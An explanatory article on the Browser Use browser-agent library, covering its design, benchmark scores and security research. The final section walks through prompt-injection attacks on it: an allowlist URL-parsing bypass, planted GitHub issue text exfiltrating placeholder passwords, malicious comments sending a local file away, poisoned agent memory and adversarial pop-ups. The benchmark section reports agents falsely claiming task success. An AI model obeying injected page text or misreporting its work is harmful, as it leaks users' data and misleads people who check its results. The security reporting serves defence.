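# Browser Use: the open-source library that lets language models operate a web browser

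## How Browser Use began and how it works

Browser Use is a free, open-source Python library that lets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, operate a web browser. A developer writes a task in ordinary English, such as finding a cheap flight, and picks a model. The library opens a browser, sends the model a description of the page, carries out the action the model selects, and repeats this until the model marks the task as finished. A program that works this way is called a browser agent.

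People have automated browsers for decades with scripts that find a button by its place in the page's code and click it. These scripts break when the site's owner moves the button, and someone has to fix them by hand. A language model can cope better with a changed page because it can read the button's label, but in 2024 models had no ready way to see a page or press anything on it. Magnus Müller and Gregor Zunic, who had both written automation bots before moving into machine learning, set out to provide one. In a February 2025 *Launch HN* post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Müller, writing as MagMueller, recalled that the two had asked themselves in November 2024 how hard the interface between language models and the web could be.

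Zunic writes in *We Raised $17M to Build the Future of Web for Agents* that the prototype took four days, though the same post also calls it a weekend project. The founders showed it on Hacker News, and the first package, version 0.1.0, came out on 6 November 2024. It was about 24 kilobytes. Its description, Browser Use's *Open-Source Web Automation with LLMs*, warned that the agent sometimes repeated the same task, slowed down on long pages, and might miss elements the user wanted. One agent cost about a cent to run.

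### The original loop

A browser turns the code of every page into a tree of elements (text, links, buttons, fields) called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Early versions of the library ran a script, buildDomTree.js, that walked this tree, kept the elements a person could see and use, and gave each one a number. In *Closer to the Metal*, a 2025 post on the company's blog, Nick Sweeting mentions several things to check when deciding which elements to keep: an element's position, its opacity, the order in which the browser paints it, and whether the page has code that responds to a click on it.

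The numbered list then went to the model inside a longer message. In *custom_prompts.py*, wenshao's (2025) adaptation of the library's prompt code for a web interface, this message contained the task, the current address, the open tabs, the interactive elements, the results or errors of the last actions, and a screenshot if the developer wanted one. The model had to answer in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. An early version of the library's own prompt required a list of actions and three short notes: whether the previous step had worked, what the model needed to remember, and its next goal. The actions came from a fixed menu, with options such as going to an address, clicking an element, typing into a field, scrolling, and extracting content.

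Take an invented task, finding out whether a town library has *Middlemarch* on the shelf. On the catalogue's home page the model receives a list like this one:

```
_[:]Welcome to the catalogue
1[:]<a>Opening hours</a>
2[:]<input>Title or author</input>
3[:]<button>Search</button>
```

The underscore marks text that gives context but takes no clicks. The model's answer might be:

```
{"current_state": {
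    "evaluation_previous_goal": "Unknown - nothing done yet",
    "memory": "Catalogue is open. No search made.",
    "next_goal": "Search for Middlemarch"},
 "action": [
    {"input_text": {"index": 2, "text": "Middlemarch"}},
    {"click_element": {"index": 3}}]}
```

The library types the title, and a box of suggestions appears under the field. Because the page has changed, the library cancels the planned click on number 3 and reads the page again. In the new list, number 3 is the suggestion "Middlemarch (George Eliot)" and the Search button is number 4, so the planned click would have landed on the suggestion. On the second turn, the model outputs a note that the title is in the field and an instruction to click number 4. The third list contains the plain text "2 copies, 1 on shelf". The model outputs the action "done" with the answer in it, and the loop ends.

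The script that numbers the elements also keeps a table of where each one sits in the page, which the program uses to turn a number into a click. *Prune4Web* (2025), a research agent that uses a script of the same name, describes how the program finds the element's address in the table and tries an ordinary click. If that fails, the program sends the page an artificial click event, which helps on sites with complicated front-end code. In Browser Use, the ordinary click went through Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation library.

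### Text or pictures

An agent can also work from screenshots alone, responding with coordinates, such as 156 pixels across and 50 down for a click. The security paper *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) treats screenshots, machine-readable text, and a hybrid of the two as separate ways for an agent to perceive a page.

The founders chose to rely mainly on text. Zunic's funding post calls vision-based methods slow, expensive and unreliable, but gives no measurements. *Evolving computer use with code*, from the competitor Browserbase, offers some support. It reports that screenshot models had learned to click at particular window sizes, missed buttons when somebody resized the browser, and could not act on parts of a page outside the screenshot. Another rival tool, agent-browser (2026), still told agents in November 2026 to prefer text snapshots and to take a screenshot only on request or for content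 that the DOM cannot represent. All three companies sell or publish tools that read page structure, so none is neutral, but the complaint about window sizes is specific enough to take seriously.

A chart or a map may be a single element in the DOM, with nothing inside it for a script to number. This is the exception in agent-browser's advice, and it is the best reason to use screenshots. Extraction scripts have other gaps too. Müller named LinkedIn's nested elements and separate scrolling areas as a problem for the library. A screenshot needs no extraction script, and it works equally well for desktop programs that have no DOM.

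In practice the library used both vision and the page's HTML. By 19 November 2024 the package's feature list opened with "Vision + html extraction". *LegalWebAgent* (2025), a legal-help agent that runs on the library, sends its model a screenshot in which each interactive element has a border and a numbered tag. The model can then use the layout and pick an element by number instead of guessing coordinates. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) describes Browser Use as an agent that skips the vision step. That description fits Müller's remark that most pages need no vision, but it doesn't apply to every setup.

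### Leaving Playwright

The first large redesign changed how commands reached the browser but left the model's side of the loop mostly unchanged. On 19 August 2025, Browser Use's *We switched from Playwright to CDP* (2025) announced that the library no longer used Playwright at all. The library now sent commands directly to Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the low-level command language that Playwright itself uses.

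Sweeting's post explains why. Playwright's Python version sends each command to the browser through a second program, a relay. Browser Use made thousands of small queries to work out which elements were visible, and the relay added a delay to each one. The browser, the relay and the Python program also kept separate records of what was happening, and these fell out of sync. If a tab crashed at the wrong moment, the relay could wait forever for a reply, and the only fix was to kill and restart it.

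Sweeting puts such cases at around 1%, and only under particular conditions. Even a rate that low can matter because an agent takes many steps to finish a task. If one step in a hundred hung, a task of twenty steps would fail about 18% of the time for that reason alone.

The replacement had three main parts. A thin library, cdp-use, gave Python direct access to CDP commands. A set of "watchdogs" listened for browser events, so the agent could react when a download started by itself or a tab crashed; previously, the library had updated its view of the page only between actions. Each element's record also now included which part of the browser owned it, which matters for frames embedded from other websites because Chrome handles them as separate targets. Sweeting says the changes "massively" sped up extraction and screenshots but gives no figures. The team also had more to maintain. Sweeting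 counts at least ten ways for a Chrome tab to crash; Playwright had handled about half of them, and the team now had to handle them all.

Sweeting ended by promising that agents shouldn't have to know the nuances of CDP. Within a year the company had reversed that position.

### Version 1.0 and the "bitter lesson"

In version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, the model writes Python instead of picking from a menu. Browser Use's *browser-use 1.0.8* (2026) sums up the design as "The model, a REPL and CDP." A REPL is an interactive session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables in between. The model writes a few lines, the session runs them against Chrome and returns the output, and the model writes the next few lines. A call to `finish(result)` ends the run.

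The gain from using Python is clearest on repetitive work, such as reading the prices off forty pages of results. A model choosing from a menu of clicks needs at least forty turns to do this, but a model using Python can write one loop and read the output.

The company moved gradually towards letting agents write their own code. Browser Use's *Changelog* first records that agents could write JavaScript for a page, and then that version 0.9.0, in October 2025, added a separate "CodeAgent" for bulk data extraction. On 1 July 2026 the company replaced the list of actions in its command-line tool with free-form Python, and version 1.0 made the same change to the library.

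Zunic, by then the company's chief technology officer, explained the reasoning in two 2026 blog posts. Their titles borrow from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on researchers' own knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* applies this argument to the code around a model. Zunic argues that a planning module or an output checker encodes its author's guess about how the model should work. The model has learned from millions of examples more ways to do the job than the author foresaw, and the added code stops it from using them. In his view, agents therefore fail because the set of actions available to them is incomplete, so developers should start with everything the browser can do and add restrictions afterwards.

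A few months later Zunic, in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, went further and counted even `click()` and `type()` among the wrappers. He argued that models can use CDP directly because they have read a great deal of CDP code in training. The post quotes Sweeting's promise about CDP and adds, "Turns out we were wrong." The watchdogs had become unnecessary, since a model that meets a crashed tab can read the error and reconnect. The team replaced them with Browser Harness, which has about 600 lines in all and includes helper functions that the agent may rewrite as it works. Version 1.0 runs on the same harness. Zunic's favourite example is a function for uploading files, which the team forgot to write. An agent that needed it in the middle of a task searched the helpers, found nothing, and wrote it. When a 12-megabyte file then exceeded the connection's limit, the agent split it into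 chunks.

These are good stories, but the company chose them, and they don't compare the two designs on the same tasks with the same model. The argument also depends on recent models, which Zunic concedes had improved a lot since the first version. When the library began, GPT-4o was the best model for browser agents, according to Browser Use's *Celebrating One Year of Progress in Browser Agents*, and a fixed menu of actions may well have suited it. Microsoft researchers make a similar point about their own code-writing agent, Webwright. They say careful scaffolding made up for what weaker models couldn't do but now constrains stronger ones. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* announced the same switch from fixed actions to model-written CDP code in June 2026. So at least three teams reached a similar design in the same year, which makes the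 idea more credible than one founder's blog would, though they could all have been following the same fashion.

The company did not delete everything. The agent in Zunic's first post still has to signal explicitly that it is done, because agents that stop whenever they have no further action to request tend to quit early. The code also limits what stays in the model's memory. A full description of a page, with its screenshot, takes up 50 kilobytes or more, and after ten or twenty of them the model loses track of the task and refers to elements that are no longer there, so the code discards all but the latest few. Version 1.0 still has helpers, including `bu.click(41)`, which closely resembles the old click by number. It also runs on Pydantic AI, an outside framework, although Zunic's January post had a section headed "I hate every other LLM framework".

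Fixed actions had advantages. A program can check a choice from a short menu before anything happens, and Prune4Web rejects any output outside its list. Microsoft's Playwright still gives coding agents numbered element references "for deterministic interaction". A developer can also rerun a record of clicks and keystrokes. Browser Use's instructions for the last versions before 1.0 explain how to save a successful run and replay it with new names and addresses, without calling the model for each click. The replay stops with an error at the first step that no longer matches the page.

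The main drawback of letting an agent write any code is that the agent becomes hard to restrict, which makes "then restrict" the harder half of Zunic's recipe. *Action space*, the documentation for BrowserGym, a research toolkit that offers both styles, labels arbitrary Python "UNSAFE!". In Browser Use 1.0 a developer can still set a domain allowlist, a list of the only websites the agent may visit, and the browser helpers block any other address. But Python can open network connections without going through the browser, and the allowlist doesn't cover most of those. The company describes the feature as "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox" and advises developers to run untrusted tasks in a container or a virtual machine.

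### Library, command-line tool and Cloud

The name Browser Use covers three products. The library is free Python code, under the permissive MIT license, that developers build into their own programs. The command-line tool gives a browser to an agent the user already has, such as the coding assistants Claude Code or Codex, and that agent decides what to do in the browser. Browser Use Cloud, the company's paid service, rents out browsers by the hour and can also run the whole agent, so that the customer sends a task and gets back a result. The *Browser Use* entry in MIT's AI Agent Index dates the Cloud interface to January 2025, two months after the library.

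The library is free, but the model it runs on usually costs money. Developers can avoid that cost by running an open model and a browser on their own machines. The default setup, however, has moved toward the company's paid services. In the last versions before 1.0, the standard example opened a local browser and used the developer's own OpenAI key. In 1.0.8, the same few lines start a Cloud browser and call the company's own model, bu-4.0, and both are billed to a Browser Use account. The Cloud browser costs $0.06 an hour. Unlike a local Chrome, it disguises the signs of automation, can route traffic through home internet addresses, and tries to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

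## What benchmark tests say about its success rate

In December 2024, about a month after the library's first release, its founders announced that it had completed 89.1% of the tasks they ran from WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. One task is to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe that uses zucchini and has at least four stars. Live sites change too often for a fixed answer key, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the agent completed the task by looking at its answer and screenshots of the run.

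### The 89.1% claim

The agent ran on GPT-4o and attempted 586 tasks. Zunic's *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* reports success rates by site, from 100% on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, down to 80% on Booking.com. The agent sometimes succeeded more often on sites whose tasks took more steps. Google Flights tasks took 36 steps on average and had the second-highest success rate, 95%, while Wolfram Alpha tasks took half as many steps and had a success rate of 83%.

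Before running the test, the team reworded some prompts, moved past dates forward by a year, and removed 55 tasks as impossible, for example because Apple no longer showed a product's price. They also changed the grading so that their judge could answer "unknown" as well as "success" or "failed". People then checked and corrected the "unknown" and "failed" verdicts, but not the "success" verdicts.

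Zunic disclosed all of this and also had doubts about the benchmark, WebVoyager. He thought it mostly tested planning and hardly tested whether an agent could handle difficult pages, such as those with other pages embedded in them. Some tasks were ambiguous even to people. He used it because he thought nothing better existed.

Removing 55 of the 643 tasks leaves 588, but the reported score covers 586, and Zunic doesn't account for the other two. A rate of 89.1% on 586 tasks means about 522 successes, which is 81% of the full benchmark if every missing task counts as a failure. That figure is too low, since some of the removed tasks really were impossible, but it limits how much the removals could have inflated the score.

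The possible error from the one-sided review is harder to put a limit on. When people check only the failures, they can't correct a run that was wrongly passed, so the score can only rise. Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge passed 450 of the 586 runs and the reviewers changed another 72 to successes, giving the reported 522. If 23 of the original 450 passes were wrong, about one in twenty, the review would have missed them, and the true total would be 499, or 85%.

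Akkil, Allaham and colleagues make the same criticism in *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), after auditing all 643 tasks. They add that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed were merely difficult, though they don't say how many. Most of them work at Emergence AI, which builds a competing agent called Agent-E, but their point about the review follows from Zunic's own description.

Akkil and colleagues found that another company, Skyvern, had also changed a task, replacing a request for a five-star cookie recipe with one for 4.5 stars or more, which is much easier to find. They also estimate that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks have answers that a model may already know or could get from a single search. They tested OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, but not Browser Use, on their own revised version of the benchmark. Operator scored 68.6%, against the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original.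 Part of that drop must come from the revision, because it replaced easy tasks with harder ones.

### A harder test with human graders

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Ohio State University, had already measured how easy WebVoyager was in *An Illusion of Progress*. They built a deliberately crude agent that could only search Google, open a result and look for the answer there. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

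Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The team took many of the tasks from an older collection written by crowdworkers and threw out those that were ambiguous, out of date or behind CAPTCHAs. Each agent started on the relevant site and was told not to use Google. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements.

Browser Use, again with GPT-4o, completed 30.0% of the tasks, while Operator completed 61.3%. SeeAct, a simple research agent from early 2024, completed 30.7%, or two more tasks than Browser Use. Browser Use's success rate fell quickly as tasks got longer. On Steel's leaderboard, which lists the same results by difficulty, it completed 55.4% of the easy tasks (those a person could do in five steps or fewer), 26.6% of the medium ones and 8.1% of the hard ones, which took a person at least eleven steps.

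The harder tasks and the ban on Google only partly explain the fall from 89% to 30%. Xue and colleagues also blame WebVoyager's judge, which reads the agent's final answer. Agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't, so the judge passed runs that had failed. When the team used that judge, running on GPT-4o, to grade Browser Use's runs on the new benchmark, it agreed with the human graders only 71.3% of the time. They suggest that false passes may have inflated the original 89.1%, though they had not regraded those runs. Zunic's team had no procedure for catching false passes.

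The team built a better automated judge, WebJudge, which ignores the agent's final answer and evaluates its actions and a selection of screenshots. Its results still depended on which language model it used. For the same 300 Browser Use runs, WebJudge gave a success rate of 40.1% with GPT-4o and 26.0% with OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 30.0% from human evaluators.

### Results by model, cost and speed

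The library works with many models, so a success rate for Browser Use is incomplete unless it names the model. Researchers at Princeton tested the library with a dozen models for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), using the Online-Mind2Web and AssistantBench benchmarks. AssistantBench consists of long fact-finding tasks with fixed answers that a program can check without a judge.

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | Listed cost of those 300 tasks | AssistantBench |
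|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 | not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | $926 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | $237 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 32.0% | $736 | 35.2% |
| o3, medium effort | 29.0% | $372 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | $9 | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 18.3% | $201 | 28.1% |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two tests. Anthropic's Claude models did best at operating websites, while OpenAI's reasoning models did best at finding facts. Higher cost did not reliably mean a better score on either test. Gemini 2.0 Flash got almost three quarters of Claude Sonnet 4's score on Online-Mind2Web at about 1% of the cost or less. However, some of the listed costs are too high. On 5 October 2026 the Princeton team reported on HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page that its software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubles the cost for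 the affected models. The team had not yet corrected the figures.

The same page gives results for SeeAct. With GPT-5, SeeAct scored 42.3%, ten points higher than Browser Use, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it scored about three points lower. These are single runs, so the smaller gap may be due to chance. The results provide no evidence that Browser Use generally performed better than SeeAct when both used the same model.

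The company's own figures for cost and speed look much better. In its one-year post of November 2025, Browser Use compared GPT-4o with BU 1.0, a model it had built for browsing (version 1.0 of the library came a year later). Accuracy rose from 71.8% with GPT-4o to 82.0% with BU 1.0, while the average task's time fell from 123 seconds to 33.4 and its cost from 39.2 cents to 1.9. The company described the tasks only as simple and didn't make clear whether GPT-4o was tested with the newer library code. It considered cost and speed "largely solved" and named reliability as the main remaining problem.

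By November 2026 the company was advertising an even faster agent, bu-ultrafast. Browser Use's *Web agents* reports a median of 22 seconds and $0.006 per task, excluding browser and network charges. These figures are for short tasks. On the company's benchmark of long tasks, its own agent took a median of 9.2 minutes.

### From 30% to 97%

On 25 March 2026 the company announced a score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web, where human graders had given it 30% a year earlier. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, called it the highest score ever. The company removed no tasks this time, and its agent passed 291 of the 300. The nine failures, which Browser Use listed, include an Airbnb search in Cleveland and a retirement calculator. The company considers two of the nine, making a frog meme and solving a chess puzzle, impossible for any browser agent.

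For one thing, the 2025 test used GPT-4o as its model, while the 2026 test used bu-max, one of the company's own products. A benchmark that the company released in January 2026 suggests how much the model can matter. *Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) describes BU Bench V1, a set of 100 hard tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The open-source library scored 35.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and 62.0% with Claude Opus 4.6. Browser Use reports that it reached 80.0% in June with Claude Fable 5, and that the 100 tasks cost $580.87.

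The 30% score was also for a different product, the free library, while the 97% was for the paid Cloud service. On BU Bench V1, the Cloud agent scored 78%, while the library's best result at the time was 63.3%, using a browsing model built by the company. Yue credits the whole Cloud package, including automatic CAPTCHA solving and browsers that are hard for websites to detect, so part of the difference is that fewer sites block the Cloud agent.

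Müller's team had also used Claude Code to rebuild the agent. In each session, Claude Code ran 20 cycles of testing the agent, reading the records of its failures and changing its code. The biggest gain came when it gave the agent Python for reading pages and extracting data, an early form of the design that version 1.0 later adopted. This process can easily produce an agent that does well on the test tasks but not on others. Müller acknowledges the risk and says most of the merging work went into rejecting fixes that suited only one task. The team kept some tasks hidden from Claude Code and saw scores improve on older datasets too. He doesn't say whether Claude Code could see any of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks.

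Finally, the company replaced the judge with one built on Anthropic's Claude. Müller justifies the change by arguing that a judge relying on screenshots will wrongly conclude that an agent made up data it collected with code, because the data never appears on screen. Steel's listing offers some support, since an agent from a competitor, Yutori, scored 78.7% with human graders but only 64.7% with WebJudge. Müller writes that the team aligned the new judge with human judges, but gives no rate of agreement.

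The published instructions for this judge are fairly generous. They count any reasonable interpretation of the task as a success, as well as a thorough search that correctly finds nothing. The judge should accept specific details only if the record of the agent's actions supports them. But the result files, as Browser Use describes them, contain the task and the agent's final answer without a record of its actions. Anyone who follows the published method therefore grades largely from the agent's own account of what it did, which is how WebVoyager's judge went wrong.

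The company has shown how much a score can depend on the judge. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic had eleven judges grade the same 104 finished runs from an internal test. The strictest passed 62.5% and the most lenient 83.7%. The company had human labels for these runs, but Zunic doesn't report the success rate from those labels.

A swing of 21 points is large, but it is much smaller than the 67-point gap between 30% and 97%, so most of the improvement is probably real. Other agents have reached the same level under human grading. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Hark's agent at 97.67% and a newer one from Yutori at 97.3%. Careerflow is the benchmark's official partner for human grading and charges $3,500 for the full set. Its table does not include Browser Use's 97%. Until people grade those runs, the score is evidence that the Cloud agent can do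 most of this benchmark, but not proof that it beats agents whose scores differ by one or two tasks.

### Scores in late 2026

WebVoyager can no longer separate good agents from very good ones. The top entry on Steel's leaderboard, a June 2026 run with Claude Fable 5, passed 610 of 615 tasks (99.19%). Its developers reported the score themselves and used GPT-5.5 as the judge. Browser Use's 2024 score of 89.1% now ranks eighth. The runs differ in which tasks were left out and which prompts were edited. Steel competes with Browser Use in selling browsers for agents, but it documents these differences more carefully than most vendors do in their own announcements.

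Browser Use has responded by writing harder tests. Its *Best model for browser agents* (2026) gives the results of Bench v2.1, last updated on 29 October 2026, which has 180 long tasks on live sites. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also one of the ranked models, marks each task out of 100 against a weighted list of requirements, so the averages include partial credit and are not success rates. GPT-6.1 Sol came first with 81.3, at $1.92 per task. The company's own agent scored 72.9 at 11 cents. The company correctly points out that no other setting scored higher at that price or below, but a DeepSeek model scored 74.0 for one cent more. The company also ran its own agent in different software from the rest, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

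The switch to partial credit reversed the company's position from January, when Yue had argued that judges give middling marks to everything and that a true or false verdict is more reliable. Zunic later found that four gradings of the same runs differed by 20 points when scored as pass or fail, but by only half a point when scored out of 100, because a slightly different judgment of a borderline run no longer changed the whole task from a pass to a fail or the reverse.

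Two days before that update, Müller introduced Odysseys2, another benchmark of long tasks. On the long tasks in *Odysseys*, an academic benchmark that also grades against lists of requirements, the strongest models succeeded only 44.5% of the time.

Browser Use's most favorable comparison is a shopping test across 500 online stores. In November 2026 the company reported that its Cloud agent had succeeded at 479 of them, or 95.8%, against 81.6% for Instinct, 78.0% for Grok Bot and 72.0% for Meta's Muse. In small print, it labels all three rivals "self-graded" and adds "Graders differ." Self-grading could make the rivals' scores too high or too low, so the size of the lead means little. The scores also changed between rounds. In an earlier round, reported in Browser Use's *Benchmarks*, Instinct scored 56.6%, 25 points lower, and the Cloud agent scored 91.8%.

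The company's most useful figures for someone who wants the same job done every day may come from a test of repeated runs. Zunic describes running GPT-5.5 five times on the same 106 tasks with identical settings. Each run completed about 89 tasks, or 84%, but which tasks succeeded varied from run to run. Only 64 tasks, or 60%, succeeded all five times, while 104, or 98%, succeeded at least once. Zunic advises developers to publish the best of several attempts, which here would mean the 98%. That figure is relevant to customers who can tell which of five attempts worked, but the 60% is closer to what they can expect if they let the agent run unattended.

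## What security tests found about prompt injection

Security researchers have studied what happens when someone has a reason to mislead the agent, unlike the owners of the websites used in benchmark tasks. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where a model will read it, such as on a web page, and the model follows it as if the user had written it.

A browser agent is vulnerable to prompt injection because the model receives the user's task and the contents of the page as one stream of text. Anyone who can post a review or a comment can write part of that page. The model has to work out from wording and position which sentences are instructions, and it sometimes gets this wrong. A chatbot that makes this mistake gives a bad answer, but a browser agent may carry out the injected instruction, possibly in a browser where the user is logged in to their email.

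### From the page to the consequence

In a hypothetical attack, a user asks an agent to compare three hotels and email the result to a friend. One hotel's page has a guest review in which an attacker has written what looks like a notice from the website, with an extra step to complete on another site. The library sends the review to the model along with the room prices. The model treats the notice as part of the task, opens the other site, and fills in a form there with details from the user's email. The library carries out every step because each one is an ordinary click or keystroke. The user still gets the comparison and may never notice the other steps.

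In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) divide a prompt injection attack into four stages: injection, perception, interpretation and execution. They wrote their attacks as helpful advice about the task instead of orders to ignore the user. OpenAI's Operator was less likely to warn about attacks phrased as advice than about commands.

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading data on another. The policy doesn't stop an agent from reading one site, keeping the contents in its history and typing them into a second. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five browser agents, not including Browser Use. One of them, BrowserOS, warns its model about prompt injection, but when running on GPT-5.4 it still copied private details to the second site in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on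 the pair of sites.

### The ARIMLABS code audit

Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik reviewed Browser Use's source code in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (May 2025). Two of them work at the security firm ARIMLABS. They criticized the library for putting page content at the end of the prompt, since earlier research had found that models give the most weight to the beginning and the end. The prompt also contained no warning about instructions hidden in pages. The only defense they found was the domain allowlist, which could be bypassed.

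A web address can include a username and password before the site's name, with a colon between them and an @ sign after them. A colon can also follow the site's name to introduce a port number. The library's check tried to remove the port number by keeping only what came before the first colon. If the address contained login details, the check therefore compared the username, rather than the site's name, with the allowlist. An attacker could pass the check by using a permitted site's name as the username, and the browser would go to whatever site came after the @ sign. That could even be a private service on the user's own computer or company network, which outsiders can't normally reach.

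The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45, released on 3 May 2025, about two weeks before the paper appeared. Checkmarx's *Use of Non-Canonical URL Paths for Authorization Decisions* lists version 0.1.28 as the first affected, so the flaw was present for about 14 weeks.

Sources differ on how serious the flaw was, which is listed as CVE-2025-47241 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. ARIMLABS scored it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026) gives the same score. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) gives 4.0, or medium. The higher score assumes an easy attack and a serious loss of confidential data, while the lower one assumes a difficult attack and no such loss. The lower score seems fair for the flaw alone, because an attacker still had to get the agent to open the address, and a developer who had set no allowlist lost no protection. The higher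 score is easier to defend for an agent that was also open to prompt injection, since the allowlist was the only barrier left. Exploit Intel records a proof of concept but no known attacks, and gives an estimated 0.19% chance of the flaw being exploited within a month.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Browser-Use package* (2025) lists no newer vulnerability in the library. The OSV entry from June 2026 is a second record of the old flaw. The lack of newer advisories is only mildly reassuring, because successful prompt injections often get no CVE number. The second problem that ARIMLABS reported, which it scored 8.8, has none.

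A developer could give the library a password under a placeholder name such as "x_password", and the library sent the model only the name. When the model gave an instruction to type "x_password" into a field, the library typed the real password instead. This kept the password from the company that runs the model, but it did not protect against a hijacked agent, because the library made the swap wherever the model used the placeholder, including in a form on an attacker's site.

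Mudryi and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent running on GPT-4o. They asked it to read the issues, or bug reports, in a GitHub repository. One issue contained planted text that replaced the agent's task with instructions to visit the researchers' server and submit every placeholder in the agent's prompt. The model never received the passwords, but the library would fill them in when the agent submitted the placeholders.

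The researchers call this a working exploit but don't report how many times they tried it. Their published code sets no allowlist. Had the parsing flaw been fixed, an allowlist containing only GitHub would have blocked the visit to their server. But if the agent was logged in to GitHub, an attacker could still have asked it to post the passwords in a public comment there.

### Planted comments and corrupted memory

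Two studies from June 2025 measured how often attacks on Browser Use succeed. Shapira and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University built a travel website with a comment section and posted malicious comments on it. They gave four agents ordinary jobs, such as summarizing a page. Browser Use opened a fresh browser without the user's logins, but it ran on the user's computer and could open files there. One comment led it to open the computer's "hosts" file, which matches website names to network addresses, and send the contents to the attackers' server. The hosts file rarely contains anything secret, but the agent could have opened more sensitive files in the same way.

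The researchers repeated their attacks on Browser Use with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running each attack 20 times on each model. Attempts to send the agent to a phishing site or stop it from working succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Attempts to steal a file or post on social media succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. With only 20 trials, an observed rate of 80% would fit a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The researchers also sometimes reworded the more complex attacks for a particular model, so the rates apply to an attacker who can practice on a similar agent first.

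Operator was harder to misuse because it asked the user to confirm sensitive actions. The team still got it to post an embarrassing comment, but mainly when the user had told it to handle the whole task alone.

In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues at Princeton tested whether simple defenses help. They used 45 WebVoyager tasks, five on each of nine websites, with GPT-4o making the main decisions. The attacker tried to get the user's name, address and date of birth sent to an outside site. Without defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on both Browser Use and its rival Agent-E.

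The team then added safety rules to the prompt and wrapped page text in labels that marked it as data. Both agents began to reject most simple attacks hidden in web pages, although the team gives measurements only for Agent-E. A few lines of text could therefore have prevented many of the failures ARIMLABS had warned about, at least when the attacker did not try to get around these defenses.

These defenses worked much less well when the false instructions were in the agent's own memory, the running record of its actions so far, probably because the added rules told the model to distrust web pages, not its memory. On Browser Use, false entries unrelated to the user's task succeeded 19% of the time, and entries on the same subject 31%. Entries that led step by step from the task to the theft succeeded 63% of the time. For a recipe search, such a chain might run from the dish to nearby restaurants,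 then to the user's address, and then to sending the address away. The same method worked 46% of the time on Agent-E, which has a separate planner that compares each step with the original request.

The researchers wrote the false entries directly into the agent's memory. A real attacker would first need access to where the agent stores that memory, for example through an unprotected file or a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access may have easier ways to steal an address, so the 63% result is relevant to fewer users than the results for web pages.

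### Tests from 2026

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked Browser Use running on small open models. They added pop-ups to screenshots of ten real websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary requests to confirm that the visitor was human, sign in again or allow notifications. Clicking the button led to a fake login page, a permissions page, or a download that stood in for malware. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 89.3% of 540 runs, including all 180 with a download.

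Warnings in the prompt did not help this time. With three different warnings, the attacks succeeded in 89.4% to 93.7% of runs, probably because these pop-ups never tell the agent to abandon its task. Clicking "Continue" is an ordinary way to get past a pop-up, so a model looking for suspicious commands finds none.

Another defense checked each action against the user's task before the agent took it. This lowered the attack success rate to 70.4% but also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. When the attacker could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, the average success rate across eleven defenses was 92%.

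These numbers are weak evidence about Browser Use as people run it now. The team tested version 0.1.29, from January 2025, with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model far weaker than the leading commercial ones. The team also defined success broadly, counting any text typed into the fake login page, even if it wasn't a real password.

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) hid the attack in an image. They ran Browser Use as a plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They controlled only a square about 300 pixels wide, like one an advertiser might buy, and filled it with an image computed to push the model towards an action they had chosen. This worked 98.5% of the time on 163 tasks, compared with 30.7% for plain text in the same space. The method requires full access to the model's internals, so it can't currently be used on closed models. The test used saved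 screenshots and checked only the agent's next action, so it doesn't show that an attacker could control a whole run.

More capable models do much better against fixed attacks, whose text doesn't change. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, without using Browser Use. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, rather than only the agent's answer, succeeded less often, on 8% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 29% with GPT-5.5.

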